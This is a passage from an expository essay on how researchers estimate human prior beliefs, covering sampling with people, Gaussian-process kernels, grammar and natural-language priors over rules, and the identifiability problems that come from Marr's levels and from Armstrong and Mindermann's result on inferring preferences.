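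Memory could also have affected the result, because students saw the training examples one at a time. In *Simplicity Bias in the Estimation of Causal Functions*, Little and Shiffrin (2009) point out that people may forget examples or remember them as simpler than they were. To reduce this problem, Little and Shiffrin showed all the data at once as points on a graph. Five graduate students each saw 108 graphs of noisy data and marked where they thought the true curve lay. The true curves ranged from straight lines to complicated polynomials and waves.

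All five students still favoured simple curves, so poor memory can't be the whole explanation. But according to a statistical model fitted to their answers, three gave the most prior probability to sloping lines and two to horizontal lines, so the assumption of a shared prior was doubtful even in this small group from one university department.

Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" to cover everything that affects how easily a learner adopts a hypothesis, including memory limits. This lets their theorem cover more kinds of learner, but the samples then also reflect any preference that comes only from forgetting.

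### Choosing between two options

A second way to draw samples adapts Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method from physics for sampling from distributions that are hard to calculate. A computer starts with some object, proposes a random variation on it, and accepts or rejects the variation according to how probable the two are. Sanborn and Griffiths (2007), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, gave the accept-or-reject step to a person. The person sees both objects and chooses, for instance, which is a giraffe. The chosen object becomes the current one, and the computer proposes another variation.

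Let *f(x)* be how strongly a person associates an object *x* with giraffes. The method assumes that the person chooses the proposed object *x\** over the current object *x* with probability

$$\frac{f(x^*)}{f(x^*) + f(x)}.$$

If so, the chain visits each object in proportion to *f*. Suppose there are only two figures and a person associates one of them three times as strongly with giraffes. The chain moves from the weaker figure to the stronger one with probability 3/4 and back with probability 1/4, so in the long run it spends three quarters of its time at the stronger figure. The samples show what the person expects a giraffe to look like before seeing one, so the hypotheses here are shapes.

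In *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo*, Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010) first tested the method on a distribution they already knew. They taught 36 people to tell farm fish from ocean fish. The heights of the farm fish clustered around 4.19 cm with a standard deviation of 0.39 cm, while those of the ocean fish were spread evenly over a wider range. The participants then chose one fish from each pair they were shown, and the average and spread of the resulting samples did not differ significantly from those of the farm fish.

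The researchers then turned to categories people already had. Eight people made 999 choices each for giraffes, horses, cats and dogs, using stick figures with nine adjustable features, such as neck length and tail angle. The average figures tended to resemble the right animals. On average, the samples for any one animal occupied no more than 0.006% of the possible combinations of features, so people rating figures picked at random would hardly ever have seen one that looked much like a giraffe.

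The same people also sorted random figures into the four animals, and the researchers averaged the figures in each group. When 80 other people compared the two sets of averages, 99% preferred the sampling method's giraffe, 73% its horse, 69% its dog and 25% its cat. However, the random figures came from a much smaller range of shapes, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of the method.

Sanborn and colleagues also consider people who choose more consistently than the formula assumes. In their model, the chain then samples from *f* raised to a power γ. If γ is 2, odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1. The hypotheses stay in the same order, but the differences between them, measured in bits, double. An engineer could estimate γ by first running the method on a category with a known distribution, such as the farmed fish, but people may choose more or less consistently in another task.

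### Setting one slider at a time

A choice between two options provides at most one bit of information. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues, 2020) gets more information from each answer by using a slider. A participant might see the word "lemon" and a patch of colour, with a slider that changes only the hue. The next participant starts from the chosen colour and adjusts how vivid it is, the one after that adjusts how light it is, and the cycle repeats.

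The method takes its name from Gibbs sampling, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that updates one part of an object at a time while holding the others fixed. If every slider setting is a sample from what the participant expects given the other two values, the chain samples from the whole distribution of lemon colours. Griffiths and Kalish showed that iterated learning is also a Gibbs sampler, alternating between drawing a rule and drawing data.

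Harrison and colleagues compared sliders and two-way choices as ways for people to match colours to eight words, including "lemon", "lavender" and "sunset". The experiments involved 422 people, and another 322 rated how well the resulting colours matched the words. The slider chains reached higher ratings in fewer steps, and they kept their advantage when the researchers allowed for the extra time each slider setting took. Averaging ten people's settings at every step raised the ratings further.

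High ratings do not guarantee a faithful copy of the prior, though. Averaging reduces the variation between answers, so it pushes the chain toward the best example. That helps for finding a convincing lemon yellow, but a copy of the prior also needs the less typical yellows in the right proportions.

The spread of the samples is hard to interpret even without averaging. Harrison and colleagues assume that people try to pick the best setting but make random errors in judging it. If so, the spread depends partly on the size of those errors. Two groups with the same beliefs would appear to have different priors if one judged colours less precisely.

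### What the samples provide and what they cost

All these methods sample from a narrow domain that the researcher defines in advance, such as bar heights, stick figures with nine features or colours with three features. An engineer who wanted a prior for physics or grammar would have to design a new task, and a chain would show only what people expect within that task.

Samples also provide little information about improbable hypotheses, which a prior still has to cover. A hypothesis with a prior probability of 2⁻²⁰ appears about once in a million independent samples. If an engineer collected 1,000 samples and gave zero probability to every hypothesis missing from them, the copied prior would fail the condition for the dominance bound. To avoid this, the engineer has to spread some probability over hypotheses that never appeared. Deciding how to spread it requires judging which of them resemble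 the ones that did appear, and that judgment is itself an inductive bias.

Collecting more samples takes many responses and a lot of participants' time. For the eight colour words, the slider chains needed 1,200 settings without averaging and 12,000 with it. The stick-figure study took between five and seven and a half hours per person, including the sorting task. Researchers usually discard the beginning of each chain because it still reflects the starting point. Neighbouring samples also resemble each other, so in the two-rule example with ten data per person, 1,000 successive rules estimate the prior only about as precisely as 190 independent samples. AI models cost less to sample from than people, and researchers have run these methods on them in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024) and *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs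 via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026), but those samples describe the models' expectations rather than people's.

The way a researcher presents the options can also distort the results. Harrison and colleagues used sliders to find out what people think a "trustworthy" or "intelligent" face looks like. A neural network trained on Flickr photographs generated the faces, and biases in those photographs may have contributed to the large share of white faces among the samples. The samples also reflect participants' own stereotypes. Harrison and colleagues therefore advise against using such samples to train machine-learning systems, as an engineer borrowing a prior about faces would do, unless the researcher makes it absolutely clear that the purpose is to study human stereotypes.

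Chains in which people send each other messages are even harder to interpret. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (2024), a review of experiments on cultural evolution, notes that biases can enter when people pay attention to information, remember it or decide what to pass on. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (2025) proposes that teachers often shorten advice to "don't do that", and learners then infer that the action is forbidden. A chain could end in a prohibition that the first teacher never intended, so its outcome would reflect communication habits as well as prior beliefs.

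What people pass on also depends on their environment. In *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* (2025), chains of people played a fishing game and left advice for their successors. When the game worked the same way for every generation, they mostly passed on which bait to use. When it changed between generations, the chains came to pass on which fish to aim for, although no participant knew about the changes. The players could learn from the game as well as from their predecessors, so the convergence proof does not apply to them. A task like the one with the bars would be better for measuring a prior, because those students learned only from the previous student's answers and did not know that anyone would learn from theirs.

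## Fitting an explicit formula to people's judgments

A formula can give a probability to every hypothesis of some kind, including ones nobody has proposed, whereas a list of samples gives none to a hypothesis that never came up. Researchers choose a formula with adjustable numbers, then set the numbers so that a Bayesian learner using the formula as its prior would answer as people do. The drawback is that they must choose the form of the formula before they know what the human prior looks like. Two well-studied cases are priors over curves and priors over logical rules.

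### A prior over curves

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves. It treats the heights of a curve at any set of points as following a joint normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and a function called the kernel specifies how closely the heights at two points go together. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

$$k(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

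where ℓ, the length-scale, controls how quickly the connection fades with distance. If ℓ is 1, the correlation between two heights is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. If ℓ is 3, the correlation at a distance of 3 is still 0.61, so the curves bend more slowly. A long length-scale therefore expresses a prior for smooth curves, which is what simplicity means in this family.

The kernel also determines how the learner extrapolates. Suppose the curves average zero with a variance of 1, and the learner has seen a height of 2 at *x* = 0. With ℓ = 1, it expects a height of 2 × 0.61 ≈ 1.2 at *x* = 1 but only 0.02 at *x* = 3. Its predictions return to the average far from the data, so it can fill gaps but can't continue a pattern the way people easily do.

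Wilson and colleagues looked for kernels that would make a Gaussian process extrapolate as people do. They showed people part of a curve, asked them to continue it, and treated each continuation as a random draw from that person's posterior. For *W* continuations *y*\*⁽¹⁾, …, *y*\*⁽ᵂ⁾ of the same data *y*, they chose the kernel settings θ that maximise

$$\prod_{j=1}^{W} p\big(y_*^{(j)} \mid y, k_\theta\big),$$

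the probability of all the continuations given what people saw. Ordinary kernel fitting has only one curve to work with. With many continuations, researchers can even skip the formula for the kernel and estimate the connection between two points from how people's answers at those points vary together. Averaging the answers first would destroy this information. If people continue a zigzag with peaks in different places, for example, the average is nearly flat.

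Wilson and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated learner, a Gaussian process with a known kernel. They generated 20 data points with a different kernel, an RBF, and had the learner continue them. From one continuation, the method recovered only the fast variation in the learner's kernel. With 10 and then 20 continuations, it also recovered the slow variation and approached the learner's kernel, as it should, rather than the RBF kernel that generated the data. The test shows that the method works when the learner is a Gaussian process, but people may not learn that way.

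In one experiment, 40 participants continued a sawtooth curve and a step curve, whose sudden jumps are difficult for standard kernels. Wilson and colleagues sorted the sawtooth continuations into three groups, estimated a kernel for each and drew new curves from it. The curves from one group's kernel continued the teeth plausibly, whereas the predictions of a flexible standard kernel fitted only to the visible data soon returned to the average. For the step curve, the researchers separated answers that looked reasonable (they took 50 to 200 seconds and varied by no more than 3 units) from the rest. The kernel estimated from the reasonable answers produced steps, while the kernel from the rest produced rapid oscillations.

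These kernels reproduced the continuations that the researchers had used to estimate them. Predicting how people would continue a different curve would be stronger evidence. Sorting the answers also gave the researchers some influence over which ones counted as human-like.

People's expectations also changed during the experiments. In another task, 20 people continued six curves in a row, the last identical to the first. Their first answers varied widely. By the end they were more confident and judged the size of the curve's variation more accurately, though they still expected distant points to be more closely connected than they were. Wilson and colleagues suggest that this error may reflect a strong prior. A kernel fitted to people's answers for the first curve would differ from one fitted to their answers for the last, so an engineer would have to decide how much practice people should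 have before their answers are used as the prior.

### Smoother than the Occam factor requires

Wilson and colleagues also asked people to rank seven curves that fitted five points. One curve used the length-scale with the highest marginal likelihood, the averaged likelihood that gives rise to the Occam factor. Another was the true curve, two were smoother than the first, and three were more complex. They collected 50 rankings for each of four data sets.

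The curve with the highest marginal likelihood received 37% of the 200 first places. The true curve and the two smoother ones received 15% to 18% each, and the three more complex curves together received less than a fifth. People penalised the smoother curves less than the marginal likelihood did, even though choosing by marginal likelihood already tends to overestimate the length-scale.

This is some evidence of a simplicity prior beyond the Occam factor, but it comes from only four data sets and depends on the assumption that people weigh the five points as a Gaussian process would. Someone who expected more noise in the data would also have a reason to choose a smoother curve.

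### Whose prior the kernel describes

The main assumption behind a pooled kernel is that different people's answers are draws from one shared model. Wilson and colleagues say this is not entirely correct, but it suits their interest in the biases people share and provides many draws for estimating them.

The assumption can produce a prior that nobody has. Suppose half the participants expect a curve to rise to 1 and the other half expect it to fall to −1. A normal distribution fitted to all the answers has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so its most probable value is 0, which no participant gave. Sorting people into groups helps, but an engineer would then need to choose one group or decide how to combine them.

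Little and Shiffrin fitted a separate prior to each of their five students instead of pooling their judgments. Their formula gives a probability to each degree of polynomial, which is the highest power of *x* in the curve's equation. When a problem was repeated, the degree of a student's curve changed in only 6% to 17% of cases, so the differences between students are probably not just noise. The method was demanding because each student had to place 1,620 points.

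### A prior over rules

For logical rules, the usual formula is a grammar, which builds each rule from the blocks of a language of thought and gives every step a probability. In a small example, each rule starts as a blank. The blank becomes a feature with probability 0.6, "_ and _" with probability 0.2, "_ or _" with probability 0.1, or "not _" with probability 0.1. Any new blanks are filled in the same way. There are nine equally likely features, made up of three colours, three shapes and three sizes. The probability of a rule is the product of the probabilities of all the steps:

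- "Blue" has probability 0.6 × 1/9 = 1/15.
- "Circle and blue" has probability 0.2 × 1/15 × 1/15 = 1/1,125.
- "Circle or blue" has probability 0.1 × 1/15 × 1/15 = 1/2,250.
- "Circle or blue, but not both" has no block of its own, so the grammar has to write it as "(circle and not blue) or (blue and not circle)". Its probability is 0.1 × 0.2² × 0.1² × (1/15)⁴, or about 1 in 1.3 billion.

(The total probability of a concept also includes other ways of writing it, such as "blue and circle".)

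Longer rules are less probable because they need more steps. The description length of "blue" is about 4 bits, and that of the last rule is about 30. If half of the probability of "or" goes to a new block meaning "one or the other, but not both", the last rule has probability 0.05 × 1/15 × 1/15 = 1/4,500, about 280,000 times as much as before. A grammar with weights is therefore a kind of reference machine, and the rules people find easy are evidence about which reference machine suits people.

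Piantadosi and colleagues used this idea to compare grammars. They asked 1,596 people online to work out the meaning of an alien word, "wudsy". Participants saw 25 sets of one to five objects. For each set, they marked the objects they thought were wudsy and then saw the correct answers. The 108 concepts ranged from "blue" to "same shape as the unique largest blue object". Each concept had two sequences of examples, and about 20 people worked through each. On average, people were right 78% of the time, compared with 56% for guessing.

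The researchers could not search through all possible grammars, so they wrote a number of plausible ones by hand. They fitted the weights of each grammar to people's answers on one sequence of examples and tested it on the other. For concepts that need only features and simple connectives, the results on the test sequences included these:

| Model of the learner | Variation in individual answers explained | Variation in difficulty between concepts explained |
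|---|---|---|
| Grammar with "and", "or", "not", "implies" and "if and only if" | 88% | 60% |
| Grammar with "and", "or" and "not" | 87% | 70% |
| Grammar with only "not both" | 84% | 61% |
| The first grammar without any preference for simple rules | 77% | 6% |
| No rules, only similarity to earlier examples | 55% | 15% |

The researchers mainly compared models by the log probability each gave to the test answers. The grammar with only "not both" scored about 520 points lower than the first grammar, while removing the preference for simple rules lowered the score by about 2,800 points. The preference for simplicity therefore mattered more than the exact set of connectives. The data were not enough to rank the best few grammars, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the first two rows of the table.

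Other concepts required comparisons between objects. On the full set of 108 concepts, the best grammar added "there exists", "for all" and "at most one", and it explained 66% of the variation in answers, compared with 58% for the first grammar in the table. Adding blocks for generalising over properties, as in "there is some colour that all the objects share", always made the fit worse.

### What the fitted weights mean

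The weights of a grammar look like a readable description of the human prior, and some of them make psychological sense. For example, the fitted prior favours using the same kind of feature twice. The first feature in a rule is about equally likely to be a colour, a shape or a size, but if it is a colour, the probability that the next one is also a colour rises from 1/3 to about 3/7. This makes "blue or green" more probable than "blue or circle", and people did find rules of the first kind easier.

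Other weights are harder to trust. In the first grammar, "circle" is about twice as probable as the other shapes, and "blue" is much more probable than the other colours. These weights probably reflect the researchers' list of concepts, in which circles and blue appear far more often than the alternatives, so an engineer who copied them would be copying the design of the experiment. Piantadosi and colleagues interpret the weight on "circle" as a bias toward circles. But they swapped shapes and colours between participants, so that one person's "circle and blue" might be another's "triangle and green", and a real preference for circles should largely have cancelled out.

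The weights also depend on the rest of the model. The fitted learner treats about half of the labels as noise and counts an example ten places back about a tenth as much as a recent one, although the earlier sets remained on the screen. Fitting the same answers with different assumptions about noise and memory would probably give different weights.

A block with a small weight is a less serious problem than a block missing from the grammar. "Implies" has a weight of only about 0.001, which adds about 10 bits to the description of any rule that uses it, and the researchers estimate that 10 to 15 further objects would make up for this. A rule that needs a missing block may have no description at all, in which case no number of examples would be enough to learn it.

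### Hypotheses in ordinary English

Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, avoided hand-written grammars by stating hypotheses in English. A language model looks at the examples and proposes up to 100 descriptions, such as "powers of two". A second model translates each description into a Python program, which a computer runs to check it against the examples. The prior for a description *C* is

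$$p_\theta(C) \propto \exp\big(\theta \cdot \phi(C)\big),$$

where φ(*C*) is a list of 384 numbers with which a small pretrained network represents the sentence, and θ contains a weight for each number. Ellis adjusted the weights until the system's predictions matched people's judgments as closely as possible. The participants never had to put a hypothesis into words.

One test used the Number Game, in which people see a few numbers from a hidden set between 1 and 100 and judge whether others belong to it. As with the three dice, the likelihood already favours the more specific hypothesis. That range contains 7 powers of two (counting 1) and 50 even numbers. If the examples are random members of the set, four powers of two are (50/7)⁴ ≈ 2,600 times as probable under "powers of two" as under "even numbers".

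Ellis used ratings from eight people and tested the system on ratings left out of the fitting. With 50 to 100 proposals, the fitted prior matched people's ratings very closely. A prior based on the probability a language model assigned to each sentence gave a decent match without any fitting. When the hypotheses were Python programs instead of English sentences, the match was clearly worse, even after fitting.

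Ellis ran the other test on the wudsy data. The system explained 81% of the variation in people's answers on sequences it had not been fitted to, somewhat more than a grammar with 28 building blocks and a search through about a billion proposals. The 81% can't be compared with Piantadosi and colleagues' 66%, because Ellis used only the first 15 of the 25 sets. Fitting was essential in this test because it allowed the prior to depend on a rule's meaning, whereas the unfitted prior depended strongly on how the rule was worded.

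Ellis then used the prior already fitted to the old data to predict how 16 new participants would learn two new concepts, "shapes with the majority color" and "shapes with the least common color". The system correctly predicted that people would learn the first concept after two sets. It predicted four sets for the second, but people needed only three. The grammar with 28 blocks could not express either concept. These results are better evidence of a reusable prior than success on new examples of old concepts, though the task and the objects were the same as before.

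The system's accuracy on the wudsy task was within 3% of people's. When Ellis fitted the weights to the correct answers instead of people's answers, the system became slightly more accurate than people but matched their answers less closely. So the prior closest to the human one was not quite the best for the task, and an engineer with enough correct answers might prefer to fit the weights to those.

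English may also be the wrong language for describing people's hypotheses. Piantadosi and colleagues asked participants what "wudsy" meant, and people wrote "tallest" both when the object had to be the single tallest and when ties were allowed. The researchers took this ambiguity as some evidence that people did not represent the concepts in English. Ellis accepts that English may differ from the language of thought and uses it as a practical substitute that covers a very large number of concepts. Translating the English into Python then resolves its ambiguities.

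### How much depends on the chosen form

A Gaussian process can describe curves too irregular for any short formula, but a single one can't easily represent a choice between two distinct possibilities, as the example with answers of 1 and −1 shows. A grammar handles such choices well, but only for rules that its blocks can express. English can express far more rules, but Ellis's system considers only the hypotheses that its language model proposes. When Ellis generated hypotheses without using the examples, the system matched people's judgments poorly. The fitted prior therefore accounts for only part of the match with people, and an engineer who borrowed it would also need the model that proposes hypotheses.

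Even if people prefer short descriptions, the researcher still has to decide how strongly the prior should favour them. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) extended Ellis's approach to several tasks, using hand-set priors that favour short descriptions to very different degrees. For number concepts, the prior falls exponentially with the number of words, so a 5-word hypothesis is about 148 times as probable as a 10-word one. For Zendo, a game in which players discover a hidden rule by building arrangements of coloured shapes, the prior falls with the square of the number of words, so the ratio is 4 to 1. For procedures that transform lists of numbers, a description half as long is twice as probable. The system matched people well in all three tasks.

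A prior with only one adjustable number has the same problem. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, divided the hypotheses in the Number Game into mathematical rules and intervals such as 20 to 30. They adjusted the share of the prior given to the rules and found that 0.9 fitted people's judgments best. Removing the prior made the fit much worse. But there are 5,050 intervals between 1 and 100, and the researchers also had to decide which rules to include. A different list of hypotheses could give a different best share, so the 0.9 figure describes people only relative to the list used.

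No prior can explain some human behaviour. When people saw the numbers 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36 and 39 in that order, they tended to infer that the rule was "numbers around 30". When 31 came near the end, they ignored it and inferred "multiples of three". An exact Bayesian learner that treats the examples as independent would reach the same conclusion in either order, whatever its prior. Piriyakulkij and colleagues reproduced the effect with a learner that keeps only a limited number of hypotheses and revises them as examples arrive. In Zendo, their system matched people best with a moderate amount of computation. A researcher who fits a prior without modelling these limits may mistake the effects of people's limited search for part of their prior.

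A prior that resembles people's can also be learned from problems written by a language model. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) describes a system that learned what curves to expect in this way. On 24 scatter plots, its predictions were closer to the curves people drew than a rival model's were. This suggests that people's expectations about curves partly reflect the curves they usually encounter. An engineer with plenty of past curves of the right kind could then learn the prior directly from them. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) does this by estimating both the average curve and the kernel from historical data. Human judgments would be most useful where no such data exist.

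A model can also match people's judgments well without an explicit prior. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave the wudsy task to large language models, which have no built-in logical blocks and no stated prior over rules. The models matched people's answers at least as well as the fitted grammars did, but made different predictions about which rules people infer.

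## What would count as having identified and understood the human prior

A model that reproduces people's answers in an experiment may have captured their prior. It may also combine a different prior with a different way of reasoning and still arrive at the same answers. To tell how much an engineer has in hand, it helps to separate four achievements, each harder than the one before:

1. Predicting people's inferences in the kinds of task used to fit the model.
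2. Having a prior that also predicts their inferences in domains where nobody has tested it.
3. Stating that prior explicitly, so that a reader can see which hypotheses it favours and by how much.
4. Explaining how the brain implements it.

The grammars that Piantadosi and colleagues fitted predicted answers in a tested task, and Ellis's system went only a little further, with two new concepts. One could test a prior in a new domain by fitting it to judgments about coloured shapes and then using it, without refitting, to predict how people continue curves.

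A model can predict people's inferences without stating their prior in a form anyone can understand. A trained network might predict accurately in every setting even though nobody can interpret its millions of numbers. A short formula might be easy to read but wrong outside the laboratory.

### Marr's levels and the copied brain

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why its answers suit that problem. The algorithmic level covers the steps it takes and how it represents the quantities involved, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. In Marr's example, a cash register adds prices because addition gives the right total whatever the order of the items, which is the computational level.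 Its algorithm may be to add the digits from right to left and carry, and its implementation may use toothed wheels or transistors.

An explicit prior is a computational-level description, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses but doesn't specify how people find those hypotheses or combine them with data. Dasgupta (2019), in the doctoral thesis *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, calls Bayesian models of thought "as-if" models for this reason. The missing steps matter because people cannot be applying Bayes' rule to a complete list of hypotheses. For example, a doctor who allows for any combination of 30 conditions would have about a billion hypotheses to consider.

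*The Bayesian brain*, a chapter of a neuroscience textbook, shows what an implementation-level explanation could look like. Suppose a nerve cell has to track whether dots on a screen are moving left or right. One input cell fires twice as often for leftward motion as for rightward, and another does the reverse. Each spike from the "left" cell raises the tracking cell's voltage by one unit, and each spike from the "right" cell lowers it by one. The voltage then equals the log₂ odds in favour of leftward motion, and the prior is the voltage at which the cell starts. If leftward motion is four times as common as rightward, the cell starts two units above zero.

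Some evidence supports the accumulation part of this model. When monkeys judge the direction of moving dots, cells in one region of the brain fire faster and faster as the monkeys watch, and the rate climbs more steeply when more of the dots move together. But the monkeys are choosing between two directions. It is much harder to say what would correspond to the starting voltage when the hypotheses are all the rules a person might think of.

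The brain may also have no separate part that holds the prior. *Neural substrates of cognitive biases during probabilistic inference* proposes that connections between cells store how strongly each cue goes with each outcome. An outcome that is common overall affects the strengths learned for every cue, so each connection stores a mixture of prior and likelihood. Researchers could still describe such a brain's behaviour with a prior, but they could not locate that prior in a particular part of the brain.

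Copying a whole brain would transfer the prior without explaining it. Suppose a computer simulated every cell and connection of someone's brain accurately enough to answer questions as that person would. The simulation would make the same inferences as the person in any domain, but its builders could make it without knowing which hypotheses the person favours or how neurons represent them.

A copy of a person would be enough for an engineer who only wants that person's judgment on questions the person could handle, because the engineer can put the questions to the copy. It would not be enough for someone who wants to change the prior, for example by removing a tendency to blame witches for isolated misfortunes. It would also not be enough for separating the prior from the evidence an adult brain has already absorbed, or for predicting which new problems the copy will get wrong.

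A copy would still make research easier, because researchers could reset it after each question and try again with different evidence. With living people, they must rely mostly on behaviour, and several priors can produce the same behaviour.

### Two priors behind the same choices

Identifiability is the question of whether the available observations could, even in principle, single out one prior as the right one. Suppose people choose between a simple rule and a complex one, and the log₂ odds of their choosing the simple rule are

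$$g\,(p + bL).$$

Here *p* is the log₂ of the prior odds in favour of the simple rule, and *L* is the evidence for it in bits, which is the log₂ of the likelihood ratio. The number *b* is the weight a person gives to evidence, which is 1 for an ideal Bayesian. The number *g* measures how consistently the person chooses the rule they think likelier, and someone with *g* = 1 chooses each rule with the probability they assign to it.

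Let Anna have *p* = 4, *b* = 1 and *g* = 1, which gives 4 + *L*. Let Ben have *p* = 2, *b* = 0.5 and *g* = 2, which gives 2 × (2 + 0.5*L*), or 4 + *L* again. With no evidence, both choose the simple rule 94% of the time. With 4 bits of evidence against it, both choose it half the time, and with 8 bits against it, 6% of the time. Yet Anna's prior odds are 16 to 1 and Ben's are 4 to 1. Many other combinations lead to the same choices:

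| Prior odds for the simple rule | *p* | *b* | *g* | Log₂ odds of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 to 1 | 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 + *L* |
| 16 to 1 (Anna) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 + *L* |
| 4 to 1 (Ben) | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 + *L* |
| 2 to 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 + *L* |

More trials of the same kind cannot separate *g*, *p* and *b*. People's choices without evidence give only the product *gp*, and the shift in their choices when they see evidence gives only the product *gb*, which leaves two measurements for three unknowns. Paying people to choose more carefully does not help either if it only raises *g*, because both products then grow in the same proportion.

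The difference matters once a machine borrows the prior and does its own updating. Suppose the evidence favours the complex rule by 3 bits. A machine that gives this evidence its full weight will favour the simple rule by 2 to 1 if it starts from Anna's prior, but the complex rule by 2 to 1 if it starts from Ben's.

Published estimates of human priors depend on choices of this kind. Lombrozo's figure of 4 to 1 in favour of a single disease assumes that people take full account of the frequencies they are given. A prior of 2 to 1 would fit the same percentages if people gave the frequencies half their proper weight and then chose twice as decisively. A useful precaution is to simulate people with known settings, fit the model to their answers and check whether the fit recovers those settings. In the example of Anna and Ben it would not, because fitting the model to Ben's answers could just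 as well return Anna's settings.

### The same problem with preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a similar result about what people want. They describe a person as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, combined with a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer who knows the person's behaviour perfectly still cannot work out the reward function, because any reward function fits if the planner ignores it and produces the same behaviour.

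The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails, because some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and plans perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always picks the worst option.

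Each of these explanations needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra instructions. A sensible explanation probably needs many more instructions, because it has to specify each bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Any sensible explanation also has a mirror image of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and plans in reverse.

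Armstrong and Mindermann's proof covers languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a reward function, have short programs, but one can design a language in which the sensible explanation is shortest. They also conjecture that sensible explanations are longer than the absurd ones, and they support this with qualitative arguments.

Opposite priors can also lead to the same choices. Someone with *p* = −4, *b* = −1 and *g* = −1 starts out thinking the complex rule is 16 times as likely as the simple one, treats evidence for either rule as evidence for the other, and then chooses whichever rule seems less likely. The formula again gives 4 + *L*, so this person chooses exactly as Anna does. Nobody would take this explanation seriously, but the choices do not rule it out, and a formal simplicity prior would not clearly rule it out either.

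Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to interpret people's behaviour, an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people probably want and what counts as roughly rational. People constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree, so they must share such assumptions. These assumptions are probably part of the human prior, so anyone trying to extract the prior would need some of it already.

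The result is less discouraging for experiments than it sounds. Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, while a psychologist fitting Anna's choices adjusts only a few numbers and can look for a way to measure one of them separately.

### Assumptions and experiments that break the tie

In an interview with Daniel Filan, the AI researcher Rohin Shah described an attempt to learn people's preferences and biases together. Shah and three colleagues simulated people with biases in small grid-shaped worlds and trained a neural network to act as the planner. With no further assumptions, a machine pursuing the preferences it had inferred received an average reward of about zero, the same as random preferences would have produced. The team then tried adding either of two assumptions. In one version, they gave the system the true preferences for half of the tasks, so that it could learn the biases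 there and use them to infer preferences in the rest. In the other, they assumed that people plan almost perfectly and let the network depart from perfect planning only as far as needed to explain the behaviour.

Both versions also assume that a person plans the same way across tasks. Shah conceded that this assumption has no exact meaning, since one can describe any two planners as a single planner that works differently in different places. In practice, using one network, which has its own bias toward simple functions, determined what counted as planning the same way.

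The counterpart for priors is a task in which the researcher sets part of the prior. Suppose a wheel of fortune picks the rule, and everyone can see that it makes the simple rule twice as likely as the complex one. If people add this 1 bit to their own preference, Anna's odds of choosing the simple rule without evidence rise from 16:1 to 32:1. Ben's rise from 16:1 to 64:1 because he chooses more decisively, so the researcher can now tell the two apart. But if Ben gives the wheel only half its weight, his odds also rise to 32:1. The researcher must therefore assume that people use stated odds in full. *The Bayesian brain* cites a meta-analysis in which people came close to doing so, on average, while giving evidence clearly too little weight.

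Another approach is to ask people for probabilities directly. Before seeing any evidence, Anna would say the simple rule has a 94% chance of being true, and Ben would say 80%. *Plinko* (2021) recommends eliciting beliefs because different beliefs can produce the same series of individual responses. Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, asked for whole distributions instead of single estimates, which shows how sure people are as well as what they expect. Both methods assume that people can report their beliefs accurately, which is doubtful when the hypotheses are rules that nobody has put into words.

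The history of one well-known bias shows how experiments can narrow the possibilities. In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards and his students asked people to imagine bags that contained mostly red or mostly blue poker chips, in known proportions. After hearing which chips someone had drawn from a bag, participants divided 100 metal washers between two pegs to show how likely they thought each kind of bag was. They consistently revised their estimates less than Bayes' rule requires.

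Dasgupta reviews three explanations for why people under-react to draws from a bag of chips. People might think that the draws vary more than they do, understand the draws but give them too little weight, or avoid extreme answers. When the two kinds of bag are mirror images of each other, the first two explanations lead to the same formula, so experiments with such bags could not distinguish them. But people also under-react to a single chip, where the stated proportions leave little room for misunderstanding. The size of the under-reaction can also change when the correct answer stays the same, which a fixed dislike of extreme answers cannot explain. Researchers moved on to other biases before settling the question.

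The weight people give to evidence may also vary with its strength. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) reports in its title that people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence. Suppose someone with even prior odds treats 4 bits of evidence for the simple rule as 3, and 8 bits as 4. A researcher who drew a straight line through those two points and extended it to zero evidence would get 2 bits, and would wrongly conclude that this person's prior favored the simple rule by 4 to 1.

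The prior that researchers infer also depends on their assumptions about how the brain represents quantities. If two objects weigh the same, people usually judge the smaller one to be heavier. A researcher who read the prior directly from this judgment would conclude that people expect small things to be heavy, although in everyday life larger things tend to weigh more. *The Bayesian brain* explains that a Bayesian's estimates can move away from what is most expected, depending on how the brain encodes magnitudes such as size and weight. Without the right account at the algorithmic level, a researcher could therefore infer a prior that points in the wrong direction.

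### Whether there is one prior to find

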